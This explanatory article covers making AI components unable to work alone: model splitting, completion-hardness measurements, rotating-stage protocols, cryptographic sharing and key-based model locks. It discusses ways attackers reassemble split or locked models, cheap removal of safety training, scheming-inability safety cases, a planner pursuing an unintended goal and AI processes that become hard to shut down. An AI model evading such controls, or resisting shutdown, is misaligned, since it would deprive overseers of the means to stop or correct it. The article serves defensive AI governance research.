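# AI components that cannot work alone: dependence as a safety measure

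## What it means for an AI component to be unable to work alone

Some proposals for making AI safer involve deliberately leaving a capable component of an AI system incomplete. The designer withholds something the component needs for its intended task, such as some of the model's parameters, a secret key, a particular chip, the means to act, or a person's decision. Such a component is called a dependent component, whatever is withheld is the missing part, and running the component without it is standalone use. Designers hope that the component will do little harm by itself if it malfunctions or if someone steals or misuses it. Most AI models are not dependent in this way, so anyone with a complete copy and a suitable computer can run one.

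### Models, components and systems

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents and found no consistent distinction between a model and a system. The distinction matters in law because the EU's AI Act gives the providers of each different duties. The paper proposes defining a model as trained parameters plus an architecture. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, usually billions of them in a large language model, and the architecture is the layout of the calculation that uses them. A system is a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

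*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2024) describes the system as a set of modules M₁ to Mₙ with connections between them, where a connection gᵢⱼ means that information flows from Mᵢ to Mⱼ. Some modules are AI models and others are ordinary software, such as a database or a web page that takes the user's question. In the simplest arrangement, the pipeline, each module's output is the next one's input: M₁ → M₂ → … → Mₙ. A component is any such module, or a piece of one.

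These arrows show where information goes, which isn't enough to establish dependence. A web page may send questions to a language model, but any other web page could do the job equally well. Mⱼ depends on Mᵢ in the sense that matters for safety only if Mⱼ fails at its task without Mᵢ and a substitute for Mᵢ is hard to get.

A company might pay its suppliers with the help of AI. A planner, which is a language model, reads the invoices and lists the payments to make. A finance officer approves or rejects each one. An executor, an ordinary program with the company's bank credentials, sends the approved payments. There is precedent for counting a person as part of the system. Sun and colleagues point out that the OECD's 2019 account of AI systems allowed human sensors and actuators, so a credit-scoring program and the bank staff who grant the loan could form one hybrid system.

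The planner is a higher-level component, one that plans, judges or directs. *Coordinator Constraints*, an undated web guide, recommends a similar division for such components, in which a coordinator may route tasks but must leave the work itself to other components.

But nothing described so far makes the planner dependent. Someone who copies its file can use it to plan payments on another computer, and a competent programmer can write another executor. Sun and colleagues hold that the capacity to act lies in the system and not in the model, but this is true of every model, including stolen and misused ones, so it offers no protection. A dependent component has to lack something that anyone who obtains it cannot easily supply.

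### The five kinds of missing part

- Parameters. One party holds some of the model's numbers and another party holds the rest. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, imagine two parties, Alice with the first layer of a network and Bob with all the later ones. Alice runs the input through her layer and sends the intermediate result to Bob, who finishes the calculation. Without Bob, Alice has a string of numbers and no payment plan.
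- A key. The holder has every parameter, but in altered form, and needs a secret to compensate for the alteration. Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning*, multiply the weights of one layer by a factor and cancel that factor further on. They divide the cancelling number between the model file and the user's key. Without the key the planner still runs and still produces output, and the output is wrong.
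- Hardware. The model works only on a particular machine, for example one whose processor contains a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. The parameters arrive encrypted and the processor decrypts them inside that area. On any other machine the file is useless.
- The ability to act. The planner has all its parameters but no bank credentials, no tools and no network connection. It can produce a flawless plan, and no money moves.
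- A human decision. Planner and executor are both complete, and the executor waits for the officer. Only the last step fails.

A planner without its key, its hardware or a share of its parameters cannot complete its calculation. A planner that lacks only an executor or approval can still complete it, so it remains a capable adviser to anyone who reads its output. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that models that only write text have fewer direct means of action than models with tools, but may still have substantial influence if people or software act on what they write. Some researchers want to use this kind of component for supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists among its priorities the use of non-agentic AI, which takes no actions of its own, as a safer guardrail for AI agents.

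The human decision is the hardest of the five to pin down. It counts as a missing part only if the executor cannot act without it, for example because the bank rejects any payment order without the officer's digital signature. If the executor merely has an instruction to wait, the approval is a rule, and anyone who can edit the instruction can remove the rule. Even a required signature doesn't prove that the officer thought about the payment, since an officer can approve hundreds of invoices without considering each one. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) draws on decades of research into automation bias, the tendency of operators to defer to a machine's recommendation over their own correct judgement, and concludes that having a human in the loop does not guarantee the quality of the judgement.

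### Forbidden, unable, and trained to refuse

A licence or a line in a configuration file can forbid standalone use, but the component would still work alone if somebody ignored the prohibition. The scheme by Song and colleagues contains both a prohibition and an inability. Its software checks each user's credential and rejects requests that fail the check. Because the software sits on a device in somebody else's hands, Song and colleagues do not assume that the check will hold, and they separately examine how much protection the key gives once the check has failed. The key makes correct use impossible, or at least difficult, for someone without authorisation.

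A model trained to refuse certain requests differs from both because its parameters still contain the ability to fulfil them. NTIA, the US agency that reported on models with widely available weights, defines a dual-use model (one that could do serious harm as well as good) to include models with safeguards against their unsafe capabilities. Those safeguards can be cheap to undo once somebody has the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a case in which researchers reversed the safety training of a large open model for under 200 dollars of computing. Refusal also doesn't restrict who can use the model. A thief could still use the refusing planner to process ordinary invoices, whereas a planner that depends on a key can't do even that without it.

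*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. It divides claims about limited capability into control-based claims (the system can issue no commands to machinery, or can use only approved tools) and intrinsic claims, which rest on the model's own properties. It classes both trained refusal and real inability as intrinsic. This grouping is reasonable for a system that stays with its operator, but it is misleading for a component that may end up with someone else, because inability may remain after the transfer when refusal might not.

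A claim of inability also has to specify what is unable. Google DeepMind argued that a model without stealth and situational awareness cannot scheme, which roughly means pursuing hidden goals of its own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the relevant object is the deployed system, including its tools, memory, controls and the people involved, because the combination may have dangerous capabilities that the base model lacks. For example, a planner that cannot pay anyone by itself can do so in combination with the executor and a distracted officer.

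### Four threats

Theft is the simplest case. When a company ships a model inside a phone app or a device's firmware, attackers can extract the file at relatively low cost, according to Song and colleagues. Martic and colleagues observe that models trained for months or years become more valuable and so more exposed to theft. If the file lacks its key or some of its parameters, a thief has to steal from two places. This protection is lost when both pieces are stored on one server behind one password.

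Misuse by the holder is harder to prevent, because the holder may have obtained the component legitimately. A customer who receives an ordinary model can use it beyond the agreed scope or pass it on. With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the provider loses control at release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that nobody can recall the weights afterwards and that users can remove the safeguards more easily than on a closed model. If a component lacked a part that the provider had to supply afresh for each use, the provider could refuse any further use. A key handed over once gives the provider much less control. Song and colleagues assume that authorised users will not share their keys, and the lock offers little protection against a user who does.

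Several partners may also own a model together without fully trusting each other. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) gives reasons they might want joint control. The public and a for-profit company can have different preferences about how a model develops and where it runs. A company might also share control with an outside body to prove that it complies with a law, since the outside body would then know how and when the model is used. Martic and colleagues set a strict standard for shared control, requiring every party to consent to every use and every step of training. This prevents any partner from running the model alone, but it also means the model can stop for everyone if one partner refuses consent or goes bankrupt.

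The remaining threat comes from the system itself. The planner might produce an unwanted payment through an error, or because training gave it a goal that its developers did not intend. If the planner has no credentials, the payment still has to pass the officer and the executor. Sienicki and Sienicki treat autonomy as a property of the whole deployment, because the surrounding software gives a model its tools, its memory and its opportunities to continue with less supervision. A designer can therefore withhold autonomy without changing the model. But the part withheld from the planner must provide stronger protection against this threat than against theft, because the planner's own output is most of what the officer sees before deciding. A thief's copy of the planner has no such way to influence the officer.

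Dependence also affects shutdown. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. When several instances of an AI run at once and feed other automated processes, halting one instance halts the whole only if the others need it, or if somebody can interrupt them too. If the company switches off its planner, the executor still sends every payment in its queue, and any second planner keeps adding to that queue. If the officer stops signing, everything stops, provided the executor cannot bypass the signature. A real dependence therefore makes one part a reliable place to intervene, although intervening there cannot recover money already sent.

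The same paper also describes people's dependence on AI. When finance, medicine or logistics rely on an AI process, the people with the authority to switch it off may have no workable alternative, which makes their authority nominal. The same design can easily make an AI dependent on people, which makes it easier to stop, and people dependent on the AI, which makes it harder to stop. Sienicki and Sienicki offer a conceptual analysis and measure neither effect.

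### "Cannot" as a matter of cost

Any component can be made to work alone if someone replaces the missing parts. Someone with half a model can retrain the other half. Martic and colleagues measure the cost of this as a fraction of the original training cost. This fraction never exceeds one, because someone can always train the whole model from scratch. Someone without the executor can write one. "Cannot work alone" therefore means "cannot work alone for less than a certain cost", and the claim means little without an estimate of that cost.

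Making a component unable to work alone also places demands on the designer, and less demanding methods generally give a weaker guarantee. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, makes the parameters very hard to recover, but Song and colleagues say it needs several orders of magnitude more computation than ordinary use. Secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate jointly on numbers that none of them can read alone, requires all of them to be online and to exchange a great deal of data. Trusted execution environments need specific chips and have little protected memory.

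How hard a missing part is to replace also depends on who has to replace it. If the company withholds the bank credentials from the planner, a thief who steals the planner loses almost nothing, because the thief has other software and another bank account. The same credentials may be very hard for the planner to replace while it runs inside the company. The planner may therefore be a dependent component with respect to unauthorised action but not with respect to theft. Assessing any design means asking what is missing, who holds it, and how hard it would be for the particular adversary to replace.

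The answers are scattered across fields with different purposes. Song and colleagues want to protect a company's intellectual property. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that work on split networks such as SplitNN aims mainly to keep data private. A post on the forum LessWrong, *modularity and assembly ai safety via thinking smaller*, starts from Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are normal in complex systems. It proposes assembling AI modules only when a task needs them and taking them apart afterwards, much as nuclear fuel plants keep little fissile material on hand. But Perrow's theory poses a problem for dependent components, because it treats tight coupling, where parts rely heavily on each other's output, as a source of cascading failures. The post therefore favours modules that operators can easily swap.

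Results from one of these fields do not automatically apply to another. A lock that stops a rival company from copying a phone app may not stop a government with a data centre. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* found relatively little prior work on splitting large models for shared control, and described the use of trusted execution environments for that purpose as still hypothetical.

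## Splitting a model between parties who must all consent

Partners who train a model together must decide who may run it afterwards. Model splitting gives each partner a separate subset of the parameters, so nobody has a complete copy and the model produces no output unless all of them take part. The partners could instead sign a contract against using the model alone, but any partner with a complete copy could break it in private.

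### The case for shared control

Splitting a model this way is attractive mainly because the model can't work unless every party consents. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence*, wants ownership of a model to be a technical property of this kind, without relying on contracts or outside enforcement. A company still couldn't run layers it doesn't have if its board went back on a promise.

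Shared control covers changing the model as well as using it. Under the strict standard of Martic and colleagues, a partner who wants to train a safeguard out of the model needs help from the partners who wanted it there.

Long also expects the field to move towards oligopoly or monopoly because training a leading model costs so much. He says that what people call open-source AI depends on large corporations giving away weights that cost them millions, and he doubts that they will keep doing so. Many small contributors could pool their computers instead, but they would want a return, and they could charge for the model only if no contributor could take a complete copy. Dividing the parameters among them would prevent this and let them earn that return.

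Long founded Pluralis Research, a company that plans to train and host models in this way, and announced in *A Third Path* (Long, 2025) that it had raised 7.6 million dollars from investors. His stake in the company is a reason to examine closely his claims that the method will work, though it doesn't weaken the argument for wanting it.

### One training step with Alice and Bob

In the 2018 example Alice holds the first layer of a neural network and Bob holds all the later ones. A single step of training goes like this:

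1. Alice runs a batch of training examples through her layer.
2. She sends the results, called activations, to Bob.
3. Bob runs the activations through his layers, compares the output with the correct answers, and works backwards through his layers to see what should change.
4. He sends Alice gradients, which are numbers that tell her how a small change in each activation would affect the error.
5. Alice uses the gradients to adjust her own layer.

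Using the finished model needs only the forward half of this exchange.

This form of consent is rather crude. Alice sees the input, Bob sees the output, and neither has to see both. If the model were the payment planner, Alice would have the invoices and Bob the list of payments. Bob can refuse all requests or stop after a certain number. To refuse only certain kinds, he has to judge them from the activations, which mean little to a person, or from the answer, which he can still withhold after computing it.

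Martic and colleagues assume that an adversary has everything except the other party's parameters. If Alice turns against Bob, she would have her own layer and the full training data, or a simulator if the model learns by acting in an environment. She can fill the missing layers with random numbers and train the model until it works again. Splitting the model protects Bob only to the extent that this retraining takes a lot of compute.

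### How to measure completion

Completion hardness puts a number on that expense. Let L be the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The untrained model has loss L₀, and the best version that came out of the original training has loss ℓ*. For any fraction α between 0 and 1, the adversary's target is

ℓ_α = αℓ* + (1 − α)L₀

With α = 1 the target is the original performance, and with α = 0.5 it lies halfway between the untrained model and the original. If the untrained model gets every image wrong and the trained one gets 40% wrong, the halfway target is 70% wrong. Completion hardness at that target is

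H(α) = inf over T′ of E[ C′(ℓ_α) / C(ℓ_α) ]

Here C(ℓ_α) is the number of steps the original training needed to reach the target, and C′(ℓ_α) is the number a retraining procedure T′ needs. E averages over random variation between runs, and inf (the infimum) selects the available procedure that needs the fewest steps. A hardness of 0.4 at α = 1 means that recovering full performance takes 40% as many steps as the original training.

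The denominator of the hardness ratio changes with the performance target. Suppose the original training passed the 90% mark after 20,000 steps and reached full performance after 100,000, while retraining takes 10,000 steps to reach the 90% mark and 40,000 to reach full performance. The hardness is then 0.5 at the 90% mark and 0.4 at full performance, even though reaching the 90% mark took only a quarter as many retraining steps. A high hardness for partial recovery therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it takes many retraining steps.

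The other difficulty is that the infimum covers every possible retraining procedure, and nobody can try them all. Martic and colleagues tried a few and reported the results as upper bounds, and they thought it likely that much faster procedures exist. Anyone relying on the split needs a lower bound, because an upper bound leaves open how much less retraining might be enough to complete the model. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show a related problem in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*: removing information about a harmful capability from a model does not by itself guarantee that the model will be slow to relearn it. They studied removed capabilities rather than missing layers, but in both cases the amount of retraining someone has measured is not a lower bound on the amount needed.

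### The 2018 results

Martic and colleagues tested five networks. AlexNet and ResNet50 classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The other three are reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. A3C and Rainbow play Atari games, and IMPALA acts in DeepMind Lab, a set of simulated 3D environments. The researchers trained each network, replaced the weights in one layer or block with random numbers, and retrained it. In one procedure they retrained the whole network, and in another they trained only the new layer or block and froze the rest. They repeated every experiment three to ten times.

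The table gives the median hardness under whichever procedure was cheapest, as a range across the layers they removed.

| Network | Full recovery (α = 1) | Halfway recovery (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.39–0.44 | 0.06–0.18 |
| ResNet50 | 0.34–0.36 | 0.02–0.09 |
| A3C | 0.11–0.66 | 0.06–0.42 |
| Rainbow, past experience erased | 0.70–0.71 | 0.49–0.58 |
| Rainbow, past experience kept | 0.39–0.52 | 0.25–0.34 |
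| IMPALA | 0.39–0.51 | 0.28–0.62 |

In many of these settings, full recovery took about 40% as much training as the original model. If that model cost $100 million to train, a thief missing one layer might have to spend up to $40 million, which would stop most criminals but few governments.

The image classifiers were far easier to recover partially than in full. Restoring a ResNet50 to half its original performance took less than a tenth of the training it had first needed to reach that level. IMPALA was an exception, since some of its layers were relatively harder to recover halfway than in full.

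AlexNet produced an odd result at the 90% mark, where the hardness was 0.5 for every layer, higher than for full recovery. The training schedule probably explains it. Martic and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, at fixed points in the run. The first cut came at batch 30,000 in retraining and batch 60,000 in the original training, a ratio of 0.5. If performance passed the 90% mark at that cut in both runs, the 0.5 hardness reflects the schedule rather than the missing layer. The schedule may also partly explain why the figures for full recovery are nearly identical across AlexNet's layers.

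The number of missing parameters had little effect on how hard a model was to complete. The first layer of A3C holds 8,192 parameters, under 1% of the network, and replacing it took 0.66 of the original training. Replacing the largest layer, which holds 93% of the parameters, took 0.33. Martic and colleagues also built a small and a large AlexNet, with about 7 million and 55 million parameters, and found no significant difference in how hard they were to complete. A partner therefore can't judge its bargaining position by the size of its share. The researchers expected a model to be easy to complete if it had lost some parameters from every layer instead of one whole layer, because a common training technique makes networks robust to that kind of loss.

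They concluded that reinforcement-learning agents are harder to complete than image classifiers. An image classifier learns from a fixed set of photographs, which the adversary still has. An agent learns from its own play, and with a layer missing it plays badly, so it has to rediscover the situations from which it can learn. The Rainbow results support this explanation. When the agent's stored experience was kept, the recovery cost was 0.39 for two of the three layers tested, about the same as for a layer of AlexNet. Without that experience, it was about 0.7 for all three. Much of the protection thus came from the missing experience, and a partner who had kept a record of the agent's play would face a lower cost. Some parts of an agent are also easier to recover than others. The recovery cost was only 0.11 for A3C's value head, which estimates how well a game is going, possibly because a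 different part chooses the moves.

Martic and colleagues suggested that designers could make completion harder, for instance by searching automatically for network layouts with a high score. They also listed advantages that a real adversary might have but their simulated one lacked, such as a record of earlier activations. Alice would have such a record after any period of normal cooperation with Bob.

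These results are old by the standards of the field, and none of the five networks is a language model. According to *SecureInfer* (2025), large language models spread what they encode across many layers, whereas image networks tend to arrange it in a hierarchy, and the layers of a language model depend tightly on one another. The 2018 figures don't show whether this would make a missing layer harder to replace, because the layers around it depend on its exact output, or easier, because the other layers hold much of the same information.

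### Pieces that stop fitting together

The closest thing to a newer measurement is in *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), by Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, all at Pluralis Research. They presented the method at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, and the company's plans depend on the property it provides.

A model can also be split among many strangers who lend their computers over the internet. Each computer runs one stage, a block of consecutive layers. A participant can leave, come back under another name and receive a different stage, so an attacker who repeated this enough times would collect every stage. The remedy is to keep changing the stages so that those from different times don't work together.

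Take two neighbouring weight matrices, W₁ in one stage and W₂ in the next. Together they compute W₂W₁. The two stages agree on a random matrix T that has an inverse T⁻¹. The first stage replaces W₁ with TW₁, the second replaces W₂ with W₂T⁻¹, and both then discard T. The change cancels out:

(W₂T⁻¹)(TW₁) = W₂(T⁻¹T)W₁ = W₂W₁

As a small example, suppose W₁ turns one input into two numbers and W₂ combines them into one output. The first change adds the lower number in W₁ to the upper one. The second change then adds twice the new upper number to the lower one. Each time, W₂ receives the opposite correction.

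| Pieces | W₁ part | W₂ part | Output for an input of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 3) | (4, 1) | 8 + 3 = 11 |
| After the first change | (5, 3) | (4, −3) | 20 − 9 = 11 |
| After the second change | (5, 13) | (10, −3) | 50 − 39 = 11 |
| W₁ part after the first change, W₂ part after the second | (5, 3) | (10, −3) | 50 − 9 = 41 |

The model gives the right answer as long as both pieces come from the same moment. The mixed pair in the last row gives 41, and an attacker who doesn't know the second change can't tell how to correct it. In transformers, the design behind current language models, each stage depends on the random matrices at both of its boundaries, so it has to match the stages on either side. Each stage holds the matrices it has just exchanged, and an attacker could use these to correct for a single change, so the protocol makes anyone who rejoins wait for two changes.

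How much this helps depends on the attacker's share of the computers. Suppose a model has 20 stages with 10 copies of each, and the attacker controls one computer in a thousand. Without the changes, the attacker will almost certainly have collected every stage after a thousand time steps, according to the formulas of Long and colleagues. With the changes, the attacker has to hold all 20 stages within three consecutive steps, and the chance of doing so even once in a million steps is about 3.5 × 10⁻²⁵. But if the attacker controls a tenth of the computers, the chance is about 42% in any three steps, and the attacker can expect to succeed within minutes. The protection assumes that the attacker controls less than half of the computers, and in practice the share must be much smaller than that.

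The protocol keeps several copies of each stage so that the model survives when a participant drops out. No participant can run the model alone, but because of the copies, none can stop it alone either. The protocol therefore gives up the strict rule that every party must agree.

The method adds little overhead. Long and colleagues tested it on two language models, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. After 10,000 changes, the models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, had moved by less than 0.01 at full numerical precision. At lower precision, rounding errors built up until the model was useless, unless the protocol kept a more precise copy of the weights on disk. For the 1-billion-parameter model, a change every 30 seconds added about 3% to response time, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to graphics memory use. In training runs on versions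 of GPT-2, an older language model, the method added 1.6% to training time and left the final quality practically the same.

To measure completion, the researchers gave the attacker every layer of a Llama 3.2 model, with mismatched changes at every boundary. The assembled model started with a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as a model filled with random numbers. Retraining it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the tokens (fragments of text) needed to reach that level from scratch.

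The 60% is higher than the 40% of 2018, but it comes from a different kind of experiment. Martic and colleagues removed one layer and left the others intact, whereas Long and colleagues kept every layer and broke every connection. Alice therefore can't infer from the newer result how hard it would be to replace Bob's share of a language model when her own share still works. The 60% is also a share of the computing power needed to reach a perplexity of 20, not of what Meta used to train Llama. In 2024 Long had promised models that would take more computing power to extract than to train, and 60% falls short of that.

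The 60% figure applies to the retraining that Long and colleagues tried. They also discuss a more direct way of realigning the pieces, which would take almost no effort but only under conditions they consider impractical and easy to prevent. Outside testing would be stronger evidence than the designers' own judgement. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) reports that the designers of several schemes for disguising the weights of on-device models declared the schemes secure after showing that a handful of obvious attacks failed. Those schemes face a different attacker, but the need for outside testing is the same. Long and colleagues ran their experiments on a single machine that simulated the network, so the overheads on a real network may differ.

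They also raise a more basic safety objection to their own design. If nobody can assemble the weights, nobody can inspect or disable them, and a group could host a harmful service without fear of a takedown. They propose that a varied set of participants jointly monitor the model's behaviour and enforce rules on its use, but this would have to work among strangers whom the protocol doesn't otherwise trust. A design that protects a model against theft can also keep the authorities from intervening, so shared control makes a model safer only if some of the participants would be willing to stop it.

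### Secret sharing and homomorphic encryption

Model splitting leaves each partner with working layers of the model. Cryptography can divide a model so that a partner's part is useless on its own, but this adds much more overhead.

In additive secret sharing, each weight becomes a sum of random-looking numbers. The arithmetic wraps round at a fixed number, as a clock does at 12. Take 101 as that number and 7 as the weight. Alice gets 60 and Bob gets 48, because 60 + 48 = 108, which wraps round to 7. To multiply the weight by an input of 5, each works alone:

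- Alice computes 60 × 5 = 300, which wraps round to 98.
- Bob computes 48 × 5 = 240, which wraps round to 38.
- Together they have 98 + 38 = 136, which wraps round to 35, and 7 × 5 = 35.

Alice's 60 gives her no information about the weight. If Bob's number were 49, the weight would be 8, and each of the 101 possible weights corresponds to exactly one number Bob might hold. *SECO* (Chen and Khisti, 2024) describes the value as perfectly hidden. A partner with only such shares has no head start on retraining, so completion hardness is as high as it can be.

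This example is easy because both parties know the input. After the first layer, the intermediate result exists only as two shares. Multiplying one shared number by another produces terms that combine Alice's share of the first with Bob's share of the second. Neither can compute those terms alone, so they have to exchange messages. Neural networks also contain steps that aren't sums and products, such as replacing every negative number with zero, and neither party can tell from its own share whether the whole number is negative. These steps need further protocols and more messages.

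Homomorphic encryption requires less communication but more computation. The weights stay encrypted even while a computer uses them, so a thief who copies its files gets nothing usable. In the version that Chen and Khisti use, each party keeps its own secret key and produces a partial decryption. The result is readable only when someone combines all the partial decryptions, so every party has to consent to each answer. Homomorphic encryption handles steps other than addition and multiplication poorly, so designers often replace them with approximations that lose some accuracy.

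Homomorphic encryption and secret sharing also offer different guarantees. Homomorphic encryption is secure only if an attacker can't solve the mathematical problem it is based on. Secret sharing doesn't need such a problem, but the parties mustn't pool their shares, and many protocols need an honest majority. Chen and Khisti combine the two methods in a split model, where one server holds the first layers and other servers hold shares of the rest. Their design protects the user's input even if most of the servers are corrupt, as long as the corrupt servers follow the protocol and only try to learn what they can. It cut the time a user must spend online by a factor of up to 9.9 compared with DELPHI, an earlier system.

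Computational overhead has kept both methods from being used with large models. In 2018 Martic and colleagues put the overhead of each multiplication at more than 24 times for secure multiparty computation, the family to which secret sharing belongs, and more than 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption. Protocols have improved since then, so those figures are not a reliable guide to the overhead for a language model today. But homomorphic encryption is still often too slow for language models that have to answer quickly, according to *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026).

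Recent runtimes for much smaller networks suggest how far encrypted computation is from being practical for large models. *PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that lets a model's owner and a data owner work out how useful the data would be for the model, without fully revealing either. It took 45 seconds with LeNet, a tiny network that reads handwritten digits, and up to 15 minutes with models of a few million parameters. To reach these speeds, the protocol shrinks the model first, tests it on a small sample of the data and keeps most of its layers out of the encrypted part. The version of Qwen 2.5 that Long and colleagues used has 500 million parameters. For models of that size, shared control currently means either protected processors or partners holding unencrypted layers, with the cost of retraining as the only barrier.

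### What part of a model is good for

Completion hardness measures how hard it is to recover the original model, but someone who holds part of a model may not want to recover it. This problem arises in PrivaDE, where the model owner, whom Wong and colleagues also call Alice, splits her network into three blocks. She keeps the weights of the first and last blocks secret and gives the middle block to Bob, the data owner, who runs it himself.

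Without the last block, Bob can't reconstruct the full model for its task. But Wong and colleagues warn that the first two blocks together "may still provide useful embeddings". An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, so that similar inputs get similar numbers. The early layers of a network tend to pick out general features and the later ones to specialise, so someone without the last layers might still be able to train a small replacement for them to do a related task.

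This is why Alice also withholds the first block. She scrambles its output with a secret permutation that the middle block undoes, and she limits how many inputs Bob can send through it. Earlier studies found that copying such a block typically takes around 10,000 queries, and Wong and colleagues want the limit far below that. Before handing anything over, Alice should measure how much accuracy the model would lose with Bob's best imitation of the first block, and how useful the first two blocks would be for other tasks if he had both. If either result looks too favourable to Bob, she calls off the exchange.

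The 2018 experiments did not include a test of this second kind. A stolen first half of the payment planner would produce no payment plans, and its completion hardness might be high. But the thief might still be able to use it without the other half to sort stolen invoices by supplier or find similar ones.

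## Tying a model to a key or to particular hardware

Model splitting requires every party to take part each time the model runs. A few partners who own a model together can manage that, but a company that sells its payment planner to thousands of customers can't take part in every calculation. It could keep the planner on its own servers and answer requests over the internet, but some customers would still want their own copy because they need quick answers, have to work offline or don't want to send their invoices to another company.

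A model lock lets the owner distribute copies and still control who can use them. Every customer gets the same file, but only authorised customers get a key. If the file leaks, it won't work without the key. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) argues that protected hardware isn't enough, because it secures only the place where a model runs. A complete copy that leaks will work anywhere, whereas a lock in the parameters stays with the file.

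Tying a model to a key or to particular hardware appeals as a safety measure because a provider could publish the file widely and still keep some control over it, whereas providers of open-weight models today give up all control. How much control the provider keeps depends mostly on what an authorised user has after unlocking the model.

### A key made of the model's own parameters

Wang and colleagues call their lock ADALOC. Its key is a list of positions in the model, with the value that belongs at each one:

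κ = {(i, vᵢ) : i ∈ S}

S is the set of protected positions, and vᵢ is the value at position i. For example, a layer might have only six weights: 0.1, −2.0, 0.3, 1.5, −0.2 and 0.1.

1. To locate the key, the owner looks for the weights furthest from zero, which tend to affect the output most. These are −2.0 in position 2 and 1.5 in position 4, so the key is {(2, −2.0), (4, 1.5)}.
2. To lock the layer, the owner sets both positions to zero and distributes 0.1, 0, 0.3, 0, −0.2 and 0.1.
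3. To unlock it, an authorised user writes the two values back.

The method ranks whole neurons (or filters, in an image network) by the sum of their absolute weights and selects the top 5% in each layer. It needs no training data, so an owner can lock an existing model. Anyone can see which weights have been set to zero, but the owner only needs to protect their original values.

A theorem in the paper applies to an idealised network with random weights. If the owner zeroes a fraction p of the weights in each of L layers, starting with the largest, the main term in the bound on the output's variance shrinks to at most (1 − p)ᴸ of its former size. With p = 0.05, that is about 60% for 10 layers and 8% for 50. The evidence that the locked model is useless comes from experiments. The theorem does not prove it, because a classifier chooses the answer with the highest score, and scores that all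 shrink together can stay in the same order.

| Model and task | With the key | Without the key | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100 (images, 100 classes) | 81.4% | 1.2% | 1% |
| BERT, AG News (news articles, 4 classes) | 87.2% | 25.3% | 25% |
| ResNet-152 after an update, Fashion-MNIST (clothing, 10 classes) | 92.6% | 10.0% | 10% |
| ResNet-152 after an update, CIFAR-10 (images, 10 classes) | 91.3% | 10.0% | 10% |
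| ResNet-152 after an update, CIFAR-100 | 88.9% | 1.0% | 1% |

The design is mainly meant to keep a model locked through updates. Owners often retrain a model for a new task after distributing it. Ordinary retraining changes every parameter, and in a locked model this can let the unprotected ones perform the new task without the key. Wang and colleagues locked a ResNet-152 that recognised handwritten digits and then adapted it to CIFAR-100. With three older locks, the updated model was between 76% and 87% accurate without the key. Largely the same researchers had developed one of those three locks, CoreLocker.

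Their remedy is to retrain only the protected values and freeze everything else. In the six-weight example, an update might change the key to {(2, −1.7), (4, 1.9)} and leave the other four weights unchanged. The owner can then send out a new key without redistributing the network. But because the frozen part is the same in every version, a former customer can still use an old key to run the old version, though not the improved one.

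Image models lose little accuracy when only 5% of the weights are updated. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, accuracy was at worst 0.8 percentage points below full retraining and often slightly above it. The language results were more mixed. On TweetEval, a test of sentiment in social media posts, the three models (BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa) scored 1.6 to 8.3 points below full retraining, so the paper's claim to match full retraining on every benchmark is too strong.

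The researchers also gave a simulated attacker the locked file and up to 20% of the relevant data. Retraining recovered at most 28.3% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, 26.6% on CIFAR-10 and 6.1% on CIFAR-100. These figures are best compared with the accuracy of a new network trained from scratch on the same data, because an attacker can discard the locked file. The paper also cites an estimate that cracking a multi-layer network might take a supercomputer millions of years, but an attacker needs only values that work, not the original ones, as Martic and colleagues found when they retrained networks with missing layers.

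All these models are classifiers. Wang and colleagues warn that a small key might work less well in models that generate text, because ability may be spread more widely across their parameters. A payment planner built on a modern language model would be one of these untested text-generating models.

### A key made of scaling factors

KeyObf, the scaling lock by Song and colleagues, withholds much less. If the owner scales a layer by α, the correction is 1/α, and the owner splits this recovery coefficient in two:

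1/α = r_emb × r_key

The embedded factor r_emb goes into the model file, and the key factor r_key goes only to authorised users.

Suppose α = 4 and the layer's output should be 3. The altered layer produces 12, which must be multiplied by 0.25 to correct it. The owner splits this correction into 0.5 × 0.5. With the key, the model computes 12 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 3. Without it, the model computes 12 × 0.5 = 6, which is twice the correct value.

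In the experiments, the error went the other way and made outputs too small, because α was between 0.1 and 0.4 and the key factors were between 10 and 50. With α = 0.25 and a key factor of 20, the embedded factor is 0.2. An output of 3 becomes 0.75 in the altered layer and 0.15 after the incomplete correction, a twentieth of what it should be. The wrong scale does harm because later layers add fixed numbers and combine signals from different branches, and these don't shrink in proportion. It would do no harm if every later step only multiplied.

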